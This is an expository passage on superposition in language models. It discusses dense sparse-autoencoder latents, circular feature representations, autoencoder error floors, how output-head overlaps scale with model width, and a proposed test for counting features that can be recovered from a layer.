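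Most of the densest latents come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. A latent can't be negative, so an autoencoder needs two latents to represent a quantity that takes both signs. One latent may be active on 40% of tokens and the other on 50%, while the quantity they represent is nonzero on almost all tokens. In such cases, counting active latents makes the model look sparser than it is.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* offers a different explanation for opposite pairs. In GPT-2 small, the less active latent in each pair always seemed uninterpretable, and the paper suggests that it may exist only to cancel the other's errors. But the same dense latents also appeared in autoencoders trained in different ways. One of these latents was active on about 40% of tokens and grew more active later in the text.

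The removal experiment makes it hard to dismiss dense latents as a training error, but it doesn't show that each one represents a single dense feature. Sun and colleagues explain fewer than half of the dense latents and suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse features. Position in the text is the clearest exception to sparsity, since every token has a position.

A few dense features need not prevent superposition among the others. In the small networks studied by Elhage and colleagues, the most important features had their own dimensions while other features shared the rest. A language model could similarly reserve some dimensions for position and other constantly needed information, and store thousands of rarer features in the remaining dimensions.

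### Circles and unexplained error

Other features don't fit a dictionary of single directions. According to Shi and colleagues, Joshua Engels and colleagues found circular representations of the days of the week and the months in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, they found that replacing only the circular part of an activation with that from another prompt had most of the effect of replacing the layer's whole activation. The circles were just as clear in GPT-2 small, but it answered only 8 of 49 questions about days correctly, so a clear circle doesn't show that a model can use it. Correlations between ordinary features can also produce a circle, as the months in Wikipedia text show.

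Whatever their origin, such shapes make the number of latents a poor measure of the number of features. A circle spans only two dimensions, but an autoencoder can cover it with a dozen latents, each active on one stretch. Shi and colleagues report that Bhalla and colleagues observed this in Llama-3.1-8B, where autoencoders used far more latents for a curved feature than the dimensions it spans. To represent calendar years, most of the dictionaries they tested had some latents for particular decades and others for the final digit.

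Autoencoders also leave part of every activation unexplained. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues fitted the unexplained share of the variance with

0.186 + 2.708 × (number of latents)^(−0.317).

On this curve, increasing the dictionary from 16,384 latents to a million reduces the unexplained share from 31% to 22%, and no dictionary size brings it below 18.6%. That floor is extrapolated beyond the tested sizes, so a larger dictionary or a different method might do better.

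The squared length of the autoencoder's error is largely predictable from the activation, with an R² between 0.70 and 0.95, and larger dictionaries mostly have large errors on the same tokens as smaller ones. Engels and colleagues divide the error into features that the autoencoder hasn't learned, a dense component, and mistakes introduced by the autoencoder. Only the dense component would be evidence against sparse features, and their method for separating it depends on an assumption about the autoencoder's mistakes. When Samuel Marks and colleagues removed the residual-stream errors from their account of a language model's computation, the model's performance collapsed.

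### What the output layer shows

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* treats each token in a model's vocabulary as a feature, which avoids the need for autoencoders. The last step of a language model uses a table, called the language model head, with one row per token. The model takes the dot product of each row with the final activation vector to score how likely that token is to come next. There are more than fifty thousand tokens and at most a few thousand dimensions, so the rows have to overlap.

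The study examined four families of models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. No row had a length near zero, and the average squared overlap between rows fell roughly as 1/m. In the study's small networks with strong superposition, the loss also fell as 1/m. To see whether language models behave the same way, it fitted their losses on four collections of text with

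L = C / m^α + a constant.

The fit used a separate constant for each combination of model family and text collection, but the same C and α for all of them. It gave α = 0.91 ± 0.04, so doubling the width removes about 47% of the width-dependent loss, compared with 50% if α were exactly 1. Published results for another model family, Chinchilla, imply an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06.

The agreement is indirect evidence for superposition. Tokens are a convenient stand-in for features, and the result isn't evidence about features in the middle of the model, such as "is about tennis". Exactly one token comes next in a text, so sparsity at the output is built into the task. The rows of the head are also readout vectors, and Garg and colleagues showed that these needn't match the feature directions.

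The measured trend in overlaps also doesn't distinguish a trained arrangement from a random one, because random directions of length 1 in m dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/m. A row with nonzero length shows only that the model scores the token, not that anyone could recover a feature's value from the layer.

The exponent has other possible explanations. Wider models in these families are usually also deeper, so the fit combines the effects of width and depth. The study assumes that depth-related loss falls at a similar rate. It also cites a rival theory in which loss falls as 1/m because many parts of the network do the same task with independent noise. It argues, however, that this theory applies mainly to networks with more capacity than they need.

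### Counting recoverable features

The direct test would be to check whether features that researchers define without an autoencoder have a packing degree above 1, in the terms of Shi and colleagues.

1. Choose a layer with m dimensions, and list more than m properties whose values can be determined from the text alone.
2. Measure how often each property occurs and how many occur together. This gives p and k for the list without using a method that favours sparse answers.
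3. Fit a simple readout for each property, such as a weighted sum with a bias and a ReLU, on some of the texts.
4. On other texts, count the properties whose R² exceeds a demanding threshold such as 0.95.
5. Compare the total error with the variance outside the top m principal components of the property values, which is the lowest error any linear readout could achieve from m dimensions.

Finding more than m readable properties in step 4 would show that the number of recoverable features exceeds the width. Beating the limit in step 5 would show that this isn't just linear compression of correlated properties. If the properties in step 2 were also rare and mostly independent, sparsity would be the likely reason that so many features can be recovered.

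Researchers also need to run the same test on an untrained copy of the model as a control. Hänni and colleagues proved that random weights can make many combinations of features readable, and Heap and colleagues reported in 2025 that sparse autoencoders can be used to interpret transformers with random weights. To show that the trained model uses the features, researchers would also have to change the features' values and check that the model's output changes as expected.

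Anthropic suggested a way to estimate the number of features without having a list of them. For each dictionary size, one calculates the information needed to store the dictionary and the latent values. With artificial sparse data in 32 dimensions, the best trade-off between information and error occurred when the dictionary had the true number of features. The team thought the same pattern in a real model would be significant evidence for real features. But the information in the latent values grows with the amount of text, while the information in the dictionary doesn't. With enough text, the extra information needed to store a larger dictionary would be negligible, and the method might again lead to too many latents.

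The main obstacle to the direct test is labelling. A property that occurs on one token in 10,000 appears only about 100 times in a million tokens, far too few to reliably fit a readout with 2,304 weights, one for each dimension of a layer in Gemma-2-2B. The easiest properties to start with are those a program can label, such as which words have appeared recently. Prieto and colleagues used a list of 10,000 words in this way for their small networks. Shi and colleagues report that Wu and colleagues compared detection methods on 500 concepts in language models. Even if all 500 were perfectly readable, there would be less than a quarter as many readable concepts as dimensions in the Gemma-2-2B layer.
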